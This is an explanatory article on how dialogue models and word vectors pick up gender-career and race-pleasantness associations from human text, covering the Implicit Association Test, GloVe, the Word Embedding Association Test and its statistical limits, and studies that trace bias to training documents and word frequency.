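# Gender and racial stereotypes that conversational models learn from human conversation: the career-family and pleasant-unpleasant associations

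## The two associations and the models in question

Conversational models are computer programs that take a message and return a reply. They learn to do this from text that people wrote, and for the chatbots of the 2010s, much of that text was conversation from social media posts and their replies. The people who write such posts hold stereotypes and prejudices, two of which psychologists have measured repeatedly. People tend to link men with careers and women with family. Many Americans also link pleasant words more readily with names common among white people than with names common among Black people. Since the late 2010s, researchers have asked whether models trained on human conversation pick up the same two associations.

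In *Does Gender Matter?*, Liu, Dacon and colleagues (2019) give a small example of what such research looks for. They trained a dialogue model on Twitter exchanges and gave it a message about someone with a really cute laugh and smile. When the message used "he", the model replied that he "really is the sweetest". When they changed only "he" to "she", it replied, "She cute but she is also kinda evil."

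In one sense the model learned this from people, because it writes nothing itself and picks its replies from a store of real tweets. But the model matched each reply to its message, and we can't tell from a single pair why changing one pronoun moved it from a warm answer to a barbed one. Liu and colleagues chose the example to illustrate a pattern, a small change of wording might lead such a model to a different reply for any number of reasons, and "kinda evil" may be affectionate teasing.

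### How the Implicit Association Test works

Researchers took the two associations from a test on people, the Implicit Association Test (IAT), which infers how strongly a person links two concepts from how fast they sort words. Greenwald, McGhee and Schwartz (1998), in *Measuring Individual Differences in Implicit Cognition*, introduced it as a sequence of five steps. Nosek, Banaji and Greenwald (2002), in *Harvesting Implicit Group Attitudes and Beliefs From a Demonstration Web Site*, put simplified versions online, one of them with career and family words. With those words, the five steps go like this:

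1. Names appear one at a time. The person presses a left-hand key for male names (John, Paul, Kevin) and a right-hand key for female names (Amy, Lisa, Donna).
2. Words appear instead. Career words (salary, office, executive) go left and family words (children, wedding, relatives) go right.
3. Names and words alternate. The left key now serves for male names and career words, the right key for female names and family words.
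4. Names appear alone again with the keys swapped, so that female names go left and male names right.
5. Names and words alternate once more. Female names now share a key with career words, and male names share one with family words.

The score is the difference between the average response times in steps three and five, the two combined steps. John and Amy, or a salary and a wedding, are easy to tell apart, so if one combined step goes more slowly, the pairing is probably the reason. Psychologists take faster responses as a sign that a pairing is easier because the person already links the two concepts, though they still dispute what the score measures.

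Greenwald and colleagues first tested the method on associations that nobody doubted. Their 32 students sorted faster when pleasant words shared a key with flowers rather than insects, or with musical instruments rather than weapons. The order of the pairings affected the gap in sorting time, which averaged 223 milliseconds for students who did the easy pairing first and 129 for those who did the hard one first. Shared first letters might also affect the results, since "female" and "family" begin with the same letter, as do "Black" and "bad". Project Implicit, which runs the test online, reports no sign of this in its *Frequently Asked Questions*.

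The score also measures only a relative difference. Someone who links both sexes with careers, but men somewhat more, gets a score in the same direction as someone who links only men with careers. The score also does not show whether the difference comes from a strong link between men and careers or a strong link between women and family.

### The two human results

Later work on the pleasant-unpleasant association set out to match a result from 26 white students at the University of Washington. Greenwald and colleagues had them sort pleasant and unpleasant words together with first names that other students had judged more likely to belong to white Americans (Brandon, Katie) or to Black Americans (Darnell, Latisha). The 26 students responded 179 milliseconds faster, on average, when white names shared a key with pleasant words than when Black names did. Only one was faster with the opposite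 pairing. Yet on a questionnaire, 19 of the same students had rated the two groups equally or favored Black people.

Greenwald and colleagues offered a rival explanation themselves. White students may know the white names better, and people tend to like what is familiar.

The career-family result comes from a far larger sample, but one that anyone could join. Between October 1998 and April 2000, visitors to a website run by Nosek and colleagues completed the gender-career test 42,105 times, and 38,797 of those attempts gave usable data. (Papers usually call these "subjects", but a visitor could take a test more than once.) The site received over 150,000 visits in the five days after two television programmes covered it. On average, visitors were 95 milliseconds faster when male names went with career words and female names with family words. Women showed the association slightly more strongly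 than men did, although they endorsed it less when asked directly.

Milliseconds are a poor yardstick across tests, because some groups respond more slowly or more erratically than others. Psychologists therefore divide the average score by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores spread from person to person. The quotient is an effect size known as Cohen's *d*:

*d* = average score ÷ standard deviation of the scores

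For career and family, the average was 95 milliseconds and the standard deviation was 133. Dividing the average by the standard deviation gives the published effect size of 0.72, allowing for rounding. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If the scores follow a bell curve, an effect size of 0.72 means that about three in four visitors scored in the stereotyped direction. The effect size describes the group, and Project Implicit's *Understanding and Interpreting IAT Results* urges caution about drawing conclusions from an individual's score.

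The race test gave 1.30 with male names and 1.03 with female names. *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016) cites the result as 1.17, which matches the average of the two. Greenwald and colleagues give 1.13 in their own discussion.

The samples behind the effect sizes of 1.17 and 0.72 are too different to show that the racial association is much stronger. The website also ran a race test with names, which gives a fairer comparison, and its effect size was 0.88. (The running text of the paper gives that figure for a version with faces, but the average of 187 milliseconds and standard deviation of 213 for names yield 0.88.) On the names test, the effect size was 1.04 for White visitors and 0.28 for Black visitors.

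That spread makes it hard to say that a model "matches" people, since the human figure depends so heavily on which people took the test. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues, who looked for the same associations in word vectors (lists of numbers that stand for words), also warn that effect sizes computed from word vectors mean something entirely different. The spread in the formula is then across words, not individual people. A model can therefore agree with the human results in direction, but agreement in size would mean very little.

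### A stereotype and an attitude

The two associations differ in kind. *A Unified Theory of Implicit Attitudes, Stereotypes, Self-Esteem, and Self-Concept* (Greenwald, Banaji and colleagues, 2002) defines a stereotype as a link between a social group and an attribute other than good or bad, and an attitude as a link between a social group or other social object and good or bad itself. *Implicit Social Cognition* (Greenwald and Banaji, 1995) had described attitudes more simply, as favourable or unfavourable dispositions.

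By these definitions the career-family association is a stereotype and the pleasant-unpleasant association is an attitude. The stereotype need not involve any dislike. "Family" was one of the pleasant words Greenwald and colleagues used in 1998, so a person could link women with family and feel warmly about both. *Stereotyping and Evaluation in Implicit Race Bias* (Amodio and Devine, 2006) proposes that implicit stereotyping draws on memory for meanings and implicit liking on memory for feelings. It also proposes that stereotyping predicts how people judge someone and form an impression, while liking predicts whose company they prefer and how much distance they keep.

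The two call for different evidence in a model. A stereotype has content that one can compare with the world. If a model's replies mention children more often when the message is about a woman, part of the explanation could be that people talk about children more often when they talk about women, perhaps because women do more of the childcare. The model would then have learned a real pattern in conversation, though whether it should repeat that pattern to a stranger is a separate question. The evidence for a stereotype is the topic of the replies, which one can measure by counting words such as "office" and "wedding".

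The evidence for an attitude is tone, and no employment statistic can show that a pleasant word belongs with one racial group. But tone is hard to interpret, because a rude reply may be a fair answer to a rude message, and friends insult each other for fun. The "kinda evil" reply is evidence of this sort. If it shows anything, it is about warmth towards women, not careers.

### The models and what they learned from

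Liu and colleagues tested two kinds of dialogue model. One was a generative model, which converted each message into lists of numbers and used them to produce a reply one word at a time. Training adjusted the model to make the words of a person's actual reply more probable. This suggests a simple way that a model could learn associations from conversation. If people use more family words when they answer messages about women, a model trained this way should come to give family words a higher probability after such messages.

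A retrieval model picks its reply from a fixed store. The model behind the opening pair converted the message and each stored reply into numbers and returned the reply that fitted best. It was trained to match each message with its actual reply rather than with replies to other messages. The store held 500,000 utterances drawn at random from the training tweets. People wrote all the replies such a model can give, including the insults, so any bias lies in what the store contains and how the model chooses from it. A generative model can exaggerate bias more because it can produce sentences that nobody wrote.

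Both models were trained on about 2.5 million Twitter exchanges, each a single message with a single reply. The generative model started with word vectors learned from other text, whereas the retrieval model started with random ones. If the generative model associates "she" with "wedding", that association may therefore come partly from the earlier text.

Other dialogue models of the period, including Microsoft's DialoGPT and Facebook's BlenderBot, learned from Reddit, where a comment and the answer beneath it can serve as message and reply. Reddit users write longer posts than Twitter users and gather in forums by interest, so models trained on the two sites may learn different patterns.

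Current chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are trained differently from the Twitter models. Their developers first train a model to predict the next piece of text across a very broad collection of web pages, books, computer code and forum threads, so conversation between strangers online is only part of the training text. Post-training then turns that model into an assistant, using example answers and ratings of its replies. The people who write the examples and give the ratings are a second human influence, which the Twitter models did not have. Post-training could weaken an association learned from the earlier text, hide it or add to it. The results from the Twitter models are now dated and cannot be applied to assistants without new tests.

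### Three claims inside one sentence

The statement "The model learned its bias from people" contains three claims, and evidence for one may not settle the others.

For a model to learn either association from conversations, the conversations must contain it. People on Twitter would have to have used more family words when answering messages about women, or more unpleasant words when answering messages about or from Black people. Researchers can check this by counting such words in the tweets before training any model. Liu and colleagues counted them in their models' replies but do not report the same count for the tweets. They state as a premise that the biases of such models come from training data.

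It also has to be true that the model learned the association from those conversations, which is a causal claim. The generative model could instead have got the association from its ready-made word vectors. The training method might also produce the association if it handles common and rare wordings differently and one group's words are rarer. The direct test is to change the conversations, retrain the model and see whether the association weakens.

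Finally, the association has to appear in what the model says. A model's word vectors could place "she" close to "wedding" without changing its replies, and an assistant might avoid a stereotype in conversation but still reproduce it in a word-sorting exercise. To test what models say, Liu and colleagues ran the he-and-she comparison on a large scale, giving each model 300,000 pairs of messages for gender and another 300,000 for race. The messages in each pair were parallel contexts, identical except that words for one group replaced words for the other. A gap between the average replies therefore cannot come from men and women appearing in different kinds of conversation.

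## How word associations are learned from text and measured in word vectors

Researchers found both associations in word vectors before they looked for them in chatbots' replies. The learning is easiest to follow in word vectors, because training them amounts to counting words and fitting numbers to the counts. Word vectors are also directly relevant to dialogue models, since the generative Twitter model that Liu and colleagues trained started with vectors learned from other text.

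### From counts to vectors

*GloVe* (Pennington, Socher and Manning, 2014) described one of the best-known methods. For every pair of words *i* and *j*, a program counts how often they occur within a few words of each other in a large body of text. This count is Xᵢⱼ.

Raw counts are hard to use because words like "the" occur near everything, so Pennington and colleagues compared ratios. In a collection of six billion words, "solid" was 8.9 times as likely to appear near "ice" as near "steam", while "gas" was about twelve times as likely to appear near "steam" as near "ice". The ratios were close to one for "water" (1.36), which is related to both, and "fashion" (0.96), which is related to neither. Word counts alone therefore capture part of the difference in meaning between "ice" and "steam".

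GloVe gives each word two vectors, *w* for the word itself and *v* for the word as a neighbour of other words. Training adjusts the numbers in them so that, as nearly as possible, every pair satisfies

wᵢ · vⱼ + bᵢ + cⱼ = log Xᵢⱼ

The dot means multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding up the results, which gives a large total when long vectors point the same way. The terms *b* and *c* are single numbers that can absorb how common each word is. No set of vectors fits every pair exactly, so training looks for the set with the smallest total error:

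J = Σ f(Xᵢⱼ) × (wᵢ · vⱼ + bᵢ + cⱼ − log Xᵢⱼ)²

The weight *f* limits the influence of chance co-occurrences. Two words that occur together 100 times or more have a weight of 1, two that occur together once have a weight of about 0.03, and two that never occur together have a weight of 0.

Nothing in these formulas mentions gender or work. But suppose that "Kevin" and "Donna" are equally common in some collection of text, and that "Kevin" occurs near "office" 400 times and "Donna" only 100 times. (These numbers are invented.) If the two names have the same *b*, subtracting Donna's formula from Kevin's leaves

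(w for "Kevin" − w for "Donna") · v for "office" ≈ log 400 − log 100 ≈ 1.4

Training therefore pushes the vector for "Kevin" further in the direction of "office", as it does the vectors for "executive", "salary" and other words that people often write near "office". After many such adjustments, "Kevin" points in much the same direction as the career words, even if it seldom occurs right beside them and nobody has labelled it a career name. If people write about Donna's wedding more often than Kevin's, training also moves "Donna" towards the family words. The learning could work this way in principle, but to check that it does, researchers have to remove documents from the text and train again.

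To compare two finished vectors, researchers usually take the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) ÷ (length of a × length of b)

The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. It ignores length, so the vectors (3, 1) and (6, 2) have a cosine of 1 even though the second is twice as long. The vectors (3, 1) and (1, 3) point in different directions and have a cosine of 0.6. Real word vectors often have around 300 numbers, but the formula is the same.

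### The Word Embedding Association Test

Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, used the cosine to build a version of the Implicit Association Test for word vectors. (Caliskan's name on the first version was Caliskan-Islam.) The Word Embedding Association Test, or WEAT, takes two sets of target words, such as male and female names, and two sets of attribute words, such as career and family words. Each name *w* gets a score:

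s(w) = average cosine with the career words − average cosine with the family words

A positive score means that the name lies closer to the career words. The test statistic then compares the two groups of names:

S = sum of s(w) over the male names − sum of s(w) over the female names

Take two male names that score 0.20 and 0.10 and two female names that score −0.10 and −0.20. The test statistic is 0.30 − (−0.30) = 0.60. That figure grows with the number of names, so Caliskan and colleagues also report an effect size:

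d = (average for male names − average for female names) ÷ standard deviation of all the scores

The averages are 0.15 and −0.15, so the gap is 0.30. The four scores average zero, and their squares add up to 0.10. Dividing that sum by four and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of 0.158, and 0.30 ÷ 0.158 is about 1.9.

That is nearly as large as the effect size can get, because the standard deviation includes the gap between the groups. If every male name had one score and every female name another, each score would lie half the gap from the overall average, so the standard deviation would be half the gap and the effect size would be 2. Variation within a group raises the standard deviation and lowers the effect size.

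The effect size therefore measures how cleanly the two groups separate, but is a poor measure of how far apart they are. Male names that all score 0.01 and female names that all score −0.01 give the maximum of 2, just as scores of 0.5 and −0.5 would. *Semantic Properties of cosine based bias scores for word embeddings* (2024) proves that the extremes require identical scores within each group, so less variation can raise the effect size without making the groups easier to tell apart. It also proves that WEAT can report no bias when associations exist. For instance, if each group contained one name at 0.20 and one at −0.20, the effect size would be zero even though every name had an association.

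With one name in each group, the effect size is always 2 or −2 unless the two scores are equal. The result also depends on the attribute words. *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* (2019) shows that a researcher can deliberately choose male and female words that make almost any target word look more "female" than another, with high statistical significance.

WEAT uses a permutation test to judge whether chance could produce a gap. It pools the names, splits them into two equal groups in every possible way, and calculates the p-value as the share of splits with a test statistic at least as large as that of the real split. The four names in the example allow only six splits. The real split has the largest statistic of the six, so the p-value is one in six, or about 0.17, which is above the 0.01 threshold these papers usually use. The career-family test has eight names of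 each sex, which allow 12,870 splits, so its p-value can go as low as 0.00008.

The published figures differ slightly from this textbook version. May, Wang and colleagues (2019) reused the test in *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders*, and their supplementary materials describe the original calculation. Caliskan and colleagues drew 100,000 random splits, fitted a bell curve to the results and took the p-value from the curve. For the four names above, this method gives a p-value of about 0.05, which is impossible to get by counting the six possible splits. They also divided by one less than the number of words when calculating the standard deviation. This makes the effect size in the example 1.64, and the maximum possible effect size 1.73 for four names and 1.94 for sixteen.

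### The two associations in web text

Caliskan and colleagues ran the test on GloVe vectors that Pennington and colleagues had already trained and released. The training text was a web crawl of 840 billion tokens (roughly, words), which produced vectors for 2.2 million different tokens. Using existing vectors left Caliskan and colleagues fewer choices that might skew the result. They took the word lists from the studies on people.

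Male names lay closer to career words and female names to family words, with an effect size of 1.81. The maximum possible was 1.94, so the sixteen names separated almost completely. White names lay closer to pleasant words than Black names did, with an effect size of 1.41. As a check, the same test on an uncontroversial association, flowers with pleasant words and insects with unpleasant words, gave an effect size of 1.50. Repeating every test with word2vec, another method of making word vectors, trained on Google News, again gave large and statistically significant effects in every case.

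The method may contribute to the strength of these results. Caliskan and colleagues mention pilot work in which raw co-occurrence probabilities gave much weaker associations. They write that compressing the counts into 300 numbers per word amplifies the pattern. Counting how often "Kevin" appears near "office" in the text would therefore probably not show as clear a gap.

The "subjects" in this WEAT are sixteen first names, not people, so its effect size of 1.81 does not mean that text is more than twice as stereotyped as the people who scored 0.72 on the IAT. A WEAT effect size also cannot exceed 2, whereas an IAT effect size has no fixed upper limit.

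If words are the subjects, a different sample of words could give a different result, and Sutton, Lansdall-Welfare and Cristianini (2018), in *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data*, found that it did. They used GloVe vectors trained on Wikipedia and news articles, and replaced the short lists of attribute words with longer ones from a dictionary that psychologists use to sort words by topic and emotion. Among the original sixteen names, male names were still closer to work and female names closer to family. When they switched to a much larger list of baby names, most of the gap disappeared.

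They don't say why. A long list of baby names probably includes many that are rare in Wikipedia and the news, and a name with few neighbouring words gets an unreliable vector. The sixteen names, which include Greg, Jeff and Donna, may instead belong to a generation that people write about in a particular way. In either case, the 1.81 describes a small set of familiar names, so it isn't a general measure of how the vectors represent men and women.

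For race, Sutton and colleagues confirmed the direction with the original names. Both groups of names lay closer to positive than to negative emotion words, but a relative score shows only that the white names were more positive.

### The word "necessarily"

Caliskan and colleagues wanted to show more than that one set of vectors contained two unwelcome associations. The preprint's first title said that meanings learned from text "necessarily" contain human biases, and its discussion argues for this in roughly four steps:

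1. A program that learns language from text learns which words people use together, and has nothing else to go on.
2. Those patterns include harmless preferences (flowers over insects), facts about the world (which occupations employ more women) and prejudices.
3. All of them reach the program in the same form, so it cannot keep the first two and leave out the third. Telling them apart takes knowledge of history and ethics that the counts don't supply.
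4. A program that learns enough to use language will therefore "inevitably inherit human-like prejudices".

Their strongest statement of the point is that "bias is identical to meaning". They were therefore sceptical of attempts to remove bias from word vectors, which they thought would also remove information. They preferred systems that keep the associations they learn but follow rules about how to act on them, just as people can hold an association and still choose to behave fairly.

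The third step is the strongest. The GloVe formula treats "insect" near "ugly" and a Black name near "ugly" in the same way. But the meaning of "bias" changes before the conclusion. In the claim that bias is meaning, the word covers any regularity, including the fact that nurses work in hospitals. It may well be impossible to learn language without such regularities, but it doesn't follow that a program must learn the one that links white names with pleasant words, because that depends on what people wrote. Caliskan and colleagues seem to accept this, since they also advise developers to choose training text with as little prejudice as possible, which would be pointless if all text contained the same amount.

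Their experiments also could not show that word vectors learned from text necessarily contain human biases. They tested two sets of vectors, and finding an association in both shows that it can happen, perhaps that it usually does. When Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017) published the work in *Science*, the title no longer included "necessarily" and said "human-like biases" instead of "human biases". The abstract says that applying machine learning to ordinary language "results in" such biases, which describes what they observed.

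A year later, Packer, Halpern and colleagues at Google (2018) compared five models, including GloVe and word2vec, in *Text Embedding Models Contain Bias. Here's Why That Matters*. All five reproduced the associations for flowers, insects, musical instruments and weapons. Their results on the social associations varied, with "some -- but not all" in line with the human results. *Universal Sentence Encoder* (Cer, Yang and colleagues, 2018) gives the figures for one of the newer models, a Google system that turns a whole sentence into a single vector.

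| WEAT effect size | GloVe | Universal Sentence Encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Flowers rather than insects with pleasant words | 1.50 | 1.38 |
| Male rather than female names with career words | 1.81 | 0.02 |
| White rather than Black names with pleasant words (names from the first IAT) | 1.41 | 0.36 |
| The same, with names from a résumé experiment | 1.50 | −0.37 |
| The same résumé names, with a newer list of pleasant and unpleasant words | 1.28 | 0.72 |

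The career-family association nearly disappeared, with an effect size of 0.02, and reshuffling the names would produce a larger effect about half the time. The racial result depended on the word lists. With the résumé names, replacing the pleasant and unpleasant words changed the effect size from −0.37 to 0.72. None of the three racial results for the encoder was significant at the usual threshold of 0.01.

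Cer and colleagues attribute the weaker associations to the training text and the mixture of training tasks. The text came from Wikipedia, news, question-and-answer pages and discussion forums, and one of the tasks used conversational messages and their replies. The model was therefore trained partly on conversation, but it apparently had not learned to link men with careers. On its own, this result would show that a model trained on conversation does not necessarily learn that association.

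### From single words to sentences

May and colleagues put the same names into short sentences such as "This is Katie" and "Adam is there", and put the attribute words into similar sentences. They chose sentences with almost no content, hoping that any association would come from the inserted word. For the Universal Sentence Encoder, the career-family effect size rose from 0.02 to 0.83 and became statistically significant. Google's apparent counterexample was therefore at least partly a failure to detect the association.

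They applied the test to seven models. In averages of GloVe vectors and in two other sentence models (InferSent and GenSen), both associations appeared in the same direction as in people, with career-family effect sizes between 1.63 and 1.84. The three newest models, ELMo, GPT and BERT, all from 2018, gave much less consistent results. These contextual models compute a new vector for a word each time it appears, depending on the words around it. Their career-family effect sizes ranged from −0.45 to 0.35 and their racial ones from −0.40 to 0.60. A negative figure means the association runs against the stereotype.

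When May and colleagues tested single words, the effect sizes for flowers and insects were −0.03 for ELMo, 0.20 for GPT and 0.22 for BERT, and none was significant. Models trained on huge amounts of English have very likely learned that people like flowers better than insects, so the cosine between two of their vectors is probably a poor measure of what they have learned. Low scores on these tests are therefore weak evidence that newer models have learned fewer stereotypes.

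Three versions of the racial test, which differ only in their lists of names and attribute words, gave p-values of 1, 0.97 and 0.0001 for ELMo when the words were placed in sentences. May and colleagues concluded that the test can detect bias but cannot show that a model has none.

Tan and Celis (2019), in *Assessing Social and Intersectional Biases in Contextualized Word Representations*, suspected that the problem lay in using one vector for a whole sentence. They kept the sentences but took the vector for the name alone, as the model computed it in that sentence. The signs were still mixed. These are their effect sizes for the two associations:

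| Model | Career-family | Pleasant-unpleasant (race) |
|---|---|---|
| ELMo | −0.10 | −0.02 |
| BERT, smaller version | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| BERT, larger version | −0.04 | 0.21 |
| GPT | 1.07 | 1.05 |
| GPT-2, 117 million parameters | 0.39 | 0.63 |
| GPT-2, 345 million parameters | −0.26 | 1.22 |

Tan and Celis report that no negative effect in their study was significant, but no negative effect could have been significant under their test. The p-value is how often a reshuffle gives a larger statistic than the real one, so a result against the stereotype always gets a high p-value. Finding out whether any of these models links women with careers would require running the test in the other direction.

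They also found that tests about race were significant more often than tests about gender in all six contextual models. In the larger BERT, 58% of the race tests were significant, compared with 12% of the gender tests. The two sets of tests used different words and covered different traits, so the gap may be due to the tests as much as the models. The results also depended a good deal on which vector was used. Across all the tests, at least one of the sentence vector and the name's own vector gave a significant result in 93 cases, but both did in only 35 of them.

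A more promising approach uses the words a model predicts instead of its vectors. *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations* (2019) compares the two methods on BERT. For the career-family association, WEAT gave an effect size of 0.50, which was not significant, and a score computed from the probabilities that BERT assigns to words gave 1.13, which was significant. For race, the two methods gave 1.00 and 0.89, and again only the second was significant, but BERT's vocabulary contained only five of the Black names. Effect sizes from the two methods are not comparable, just as those from WEAT and the IAT are not. Still, BERT had evidently learned an association that its vectors, measured by cosine, did not clearly show.

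### Whether a score predicts behaviour

Most people care about the angle between two word vectors only if it affects what a system does. For several years, researchers assumed that a system built on less biased vectors would behave better.

Packer and colleagues give an example in which vectors did affect behaviour. They trained simple programs to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, using 2,000 reviews and several sets of ready-made vectors. Then they added "reviewed by" and a name to the end of 100 short reviews and compared the ratings for different groups of names. The gaps depended on which vectors the program used. As a check, they tested a version without ready-made vectors and found that the gaps did not come from the film reviews.

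Packer and colleagues' other example is closer to a dialogue model. They imagined a messaging app that suggests the reply whose vector lies closest to the message, much as a retrieval model does. Using the Universal Sentence Encoder, they asked questions about 200 occupations, such as "Will the plumber be there today?", and compared the scores of "Yes, she will" and "Yes, he will". For some occupations, one pronoun scored clearly higher. A preference for "she" is unobjectionable for "waitress", but they thought many of the other preferences would concern a developer. The same encoder had scored 0.02 on the career-family test. That test doesn't measure associations between gender and particular occupations, but a developer who relied on its score would have been badly misled about gender in the app's replies.

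Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, tested the assumption that bias in word vectors predicts bias in systems built on them. They trained word vectors, measured their bias with WEAT, built a system that used them and measured how unequally it performed. They then made the vectors more or less biased and repeated the measurements. They changed the bias either by removing some stereotyped or counter-stereotyped sentences from the training text or by moving finished vectors closer together or further apart.

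One of the systems worked out which person a pronoun refers to. In "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients", "he" is the physician, and the answer should stay the same if "she" replaces "he". A biased system makes more mistakes with "she". The other systems detected hate speech in English and Spanish tweets. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues compared how well these systems handled tweets aimed at different groups.

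WEAT scores mostly did not rise and fall with the unfairness of the systems, as they would have if WEAT were a good guide. For pronouns, WEAT scores and unfairness correlated moderately when the vectors came from word2vec, but not when they came from fastText, a similar method that also uses parts of words. For hate speech, the two had no consistent relationship in either language, and in some conditions the correlation was negative. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues advised researchers to stop using WEAT to measure bias in models, though they still recommend it for describing human texts.

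*Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (Katô and Miyao, 2024) traced part of the failure to earlier work that had often compared two different biases. For example, a list that contrasts mathematics with the arts is a poor measure of bias about physicians and secretaries. Katô and Miyao made 45 sets of vectors with varying amounts of bias and ran WEAT with the same occupations and pronouns that appear in the pronoun task. The correlation rose to between 0.83 and 0.91, compared with between −0.20 and 0.09 for the standard career-family lists.

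The high figures may somewhat overstate how well WEAT predicts behaviour, because Katô and Miyao had altered the vectors with expanded versions of the same word lists. The pronoun system also still showed a noticeable gap in performance when its vectors had a WEAT score of zero. But the contrast suggests that a score can predict behaviour when the test and the task involve the same words and the task depends on linking them.

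Matching the words did not help with hate speech. Katô and Miyao compared how well a detector handled tweets that resembled white and African American English. The correlations with WEAT lay between −0.23 and 0.24, even with words drawn from the tweets themselves. Katô and Miyao suggest that this task is different because a tweet can contain a hateful word without being hateful, whereas WEAT measures each word by itself. This is a particular problem for the pleasant-unpleasant association, because the evidence for it in a dialogue model is the tone of whole replies.

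These systems resolved pronouns or classified tweets. None of them generated text, which Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues list as a limitation of their study. A WEAT score for the vectors inside a dialogue model is therefore weak evidence about its replies. Researchers who want to know how often the model mentions weddings to or about women have to count those mentions in its replies.

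## Whether the training text is the cause

Word vectors could show the same association as people without having learned it from human writing. Researchers can check by removing some of the training text and training the vectors again.

### Removing documents from the text

Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings*, ran that check with GloVe separately on 29,344 Simple English Wikipedia articles (17 million words) and 1.4 million *New York Times* articles from 1987 to 2007 (976 million words). They define a document's contribution to a WEAT effect size as the effect size with the document minus the effect size without it.

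Training a new model for every missing article would take far too long. It would also reveal little, because two training runs on identical text give slightly different results, and that difference hides the effect of a typical article. Brunet and colleagues therefore estimated each contribution with a technique called an influence function:

1. Subtract the document's word counts from the totals.
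2. Take each test word in the document, such as "physics" or "she". Training had stopped where small changes to the word's vector no longer reduced the error. With the new counts this is no longer quite true, and the error slopes in some direction.
3. Estimate how far the vector would have to move before the error stopped falling:

new vector ≈ old vector − H⁻¹ × (slope with new counts − slope with old counts)

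4. Recalculate the effect size with the moved vectors.

H is a table of numbers that describes how sharply the error curves around the old vector. It would have about 86 million rows if it covered everything GloVe learned from the *New York Times*. Brunet and colleagues avoided this by assuming that only the word's own vector changes, so each word needs a table with only 200 rows.

That is a drastic simplification, so they tested it. They removed sets of between 10 and 10,000 documents, trained five new models on the remaining text after each removal, and compared the real effect sizes with the estimates. The estimates agreed almost perfectly with the real values (r² of at least 0.985), although they understated the change when a removal reversed the association.

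Their gender test compared science and arts words. In the *New York Times*, science words lay closer to male words and arts words to female ones, with an effect size of 1.14. Removing the 1,000 articles that contributed most, 0.07% of the total, reversed the association. Removing 10,000 articles at random made no significant difference in any of six attempts. In the Simple English Wikipedia, the effect size started at 0.96 and changed as follows:

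| Articles removed | Removing those that raised the effect size most | Removing those that lowered it most |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −40% | +32% |
| 30 | −57% | +53% |
| 100 | −147% | +79% |
| 300 | −187% | +84% |

A fall of more than 100% means that science words ended up closer to the female words.

The influence of most of these newspaper articles is easy to explain. Obituaries of male astronomers strengthened the association, and "For Women in Astronomy, a Glass Ceiling in the Sky" weakened it. Some influential articles contained only synonyms of the science and arts words in the test. A few are puzzling, such as a report on two firms buying the department store Neiman Marcus. When Brunet and colleagues removed the 10,000 articles that most influenced the association in GloVe, the effect size also fell in word2vec, another training method, from 1.35 to 0.11.

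The content of the text does cause this association. But the tiny percentages don't measure how much of the newspaper is stereotyped. Brunet and colleagues picked articles for their effect on this one number, and removing the extreme cases will shift almost any average. Many of the articles they picked also contained "astronomy" or "hers", the rarest words in their lists. WEAT gives every word in a list equal weight, and a few articles can change a rare word's vector a lot.

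The tests did not include career and family words or people's names. The second test compared musical instruments and weapons with pleasant and unpleasant words, and the estimates were just as accurate. The method therefore works for pleasant-unpleasant associations, but that test provides no evidence about how people write about racial groups.

### Rare names and unpleasant words

Removing an article changes how often a word occurs and which words surround it, and both affect the word's vector. This matters most for race, because typically Black names are rare in most large collections of text. *Unmasking the Mask* (2021) reports 491,860 occurrences of "James" and 73,431 of "Carl" in Wikipedia and a collection of books combined, but only 10,382 of "Tyrone" and 6,292 of "Jamal".

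Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues (2023), in *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics*, showed that word frequency alone can create an apparent bias. They shuffled the words of the English Wikipedia five times and trained new vectors on each version. In shuffled text, "nurse" occurs near "she" only by chance, so a sound measure should show no bias. Yet common words were closer to male words such as "he" and "his" with both GloVe and word2vec. With GloVe, rare words were closer to female words.

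Valentini and colleagues suspect that the cause is the gap between the pronouns themselves, since "he" occurs 11.8 million times in their text and "she" 3.5 million. Word vectors carry traces of frequency, so common words end up near the commoner pronoun. They also tried a measure that skips the vectors and compares the counts directly:

log (probability of the word near female words ÷ probability of the word near male words)

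This measure leaned slightly towards men for words of every frequency, but it showed no clear tendency to rate common words as more male.

The same thing could happen with race. People use pleasant words more often than unpleasant ones. If training places common words near each other and rare words near each other, then rare names such as Jamal and Latisha will lie closer to unpleasant words, even if nobody has written anything unkind about people with those names.

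Van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues (2022), in *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict anti-Black Bias Across Regions*, found signs of this in 1.12 billion tweets from 214 American metropolitan areas. They trained a word2vec model on tweets from all the areas together, continued training it separately on 500,000 tweets from each area, and ran the racial WEAT on each resulting model. Areas with higher WEAT scores also had higher average scores on the racial IAT. The correlation was only 0.23, but controlling for poverty, education, population density and other differences hardly changed it.

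Controlling for how often Black names appeared in each area's tweets relative to white names reduced the link with the IAT to 0.06, which was no longer significant. The same happened to the links with four other measures. Three of those had run in an unexpected direction even before the control, in that areas with higher WEAT scores had less racial resentment, less opposition to affirmative action and less segregated housing. The WEAT score mostly reflected how rare Black names were in the tweets, which depended on how many Black people lived in the area.

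Van Loon and colleagues call the anti-Black bias they measured "a complete methodological artifact". This goes further than their evidence, which concerns why the score varies from one area to another. A comparison between areas would miss any association that is about equally strong in all of them. Such an association is more likely because the models had a common starting point. To find out whether name frequency explains the whole score, researchers would have to compare Black and white names that are equally common in the same text.

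### Whether rarity is itself unequal coverage

Names can be rare in text because few people have them, or because writers write less about the people who do. The tweets mainly support the first explanation. *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?* (Nayeem and Rafiei, 2026) offers some evidence for the second.

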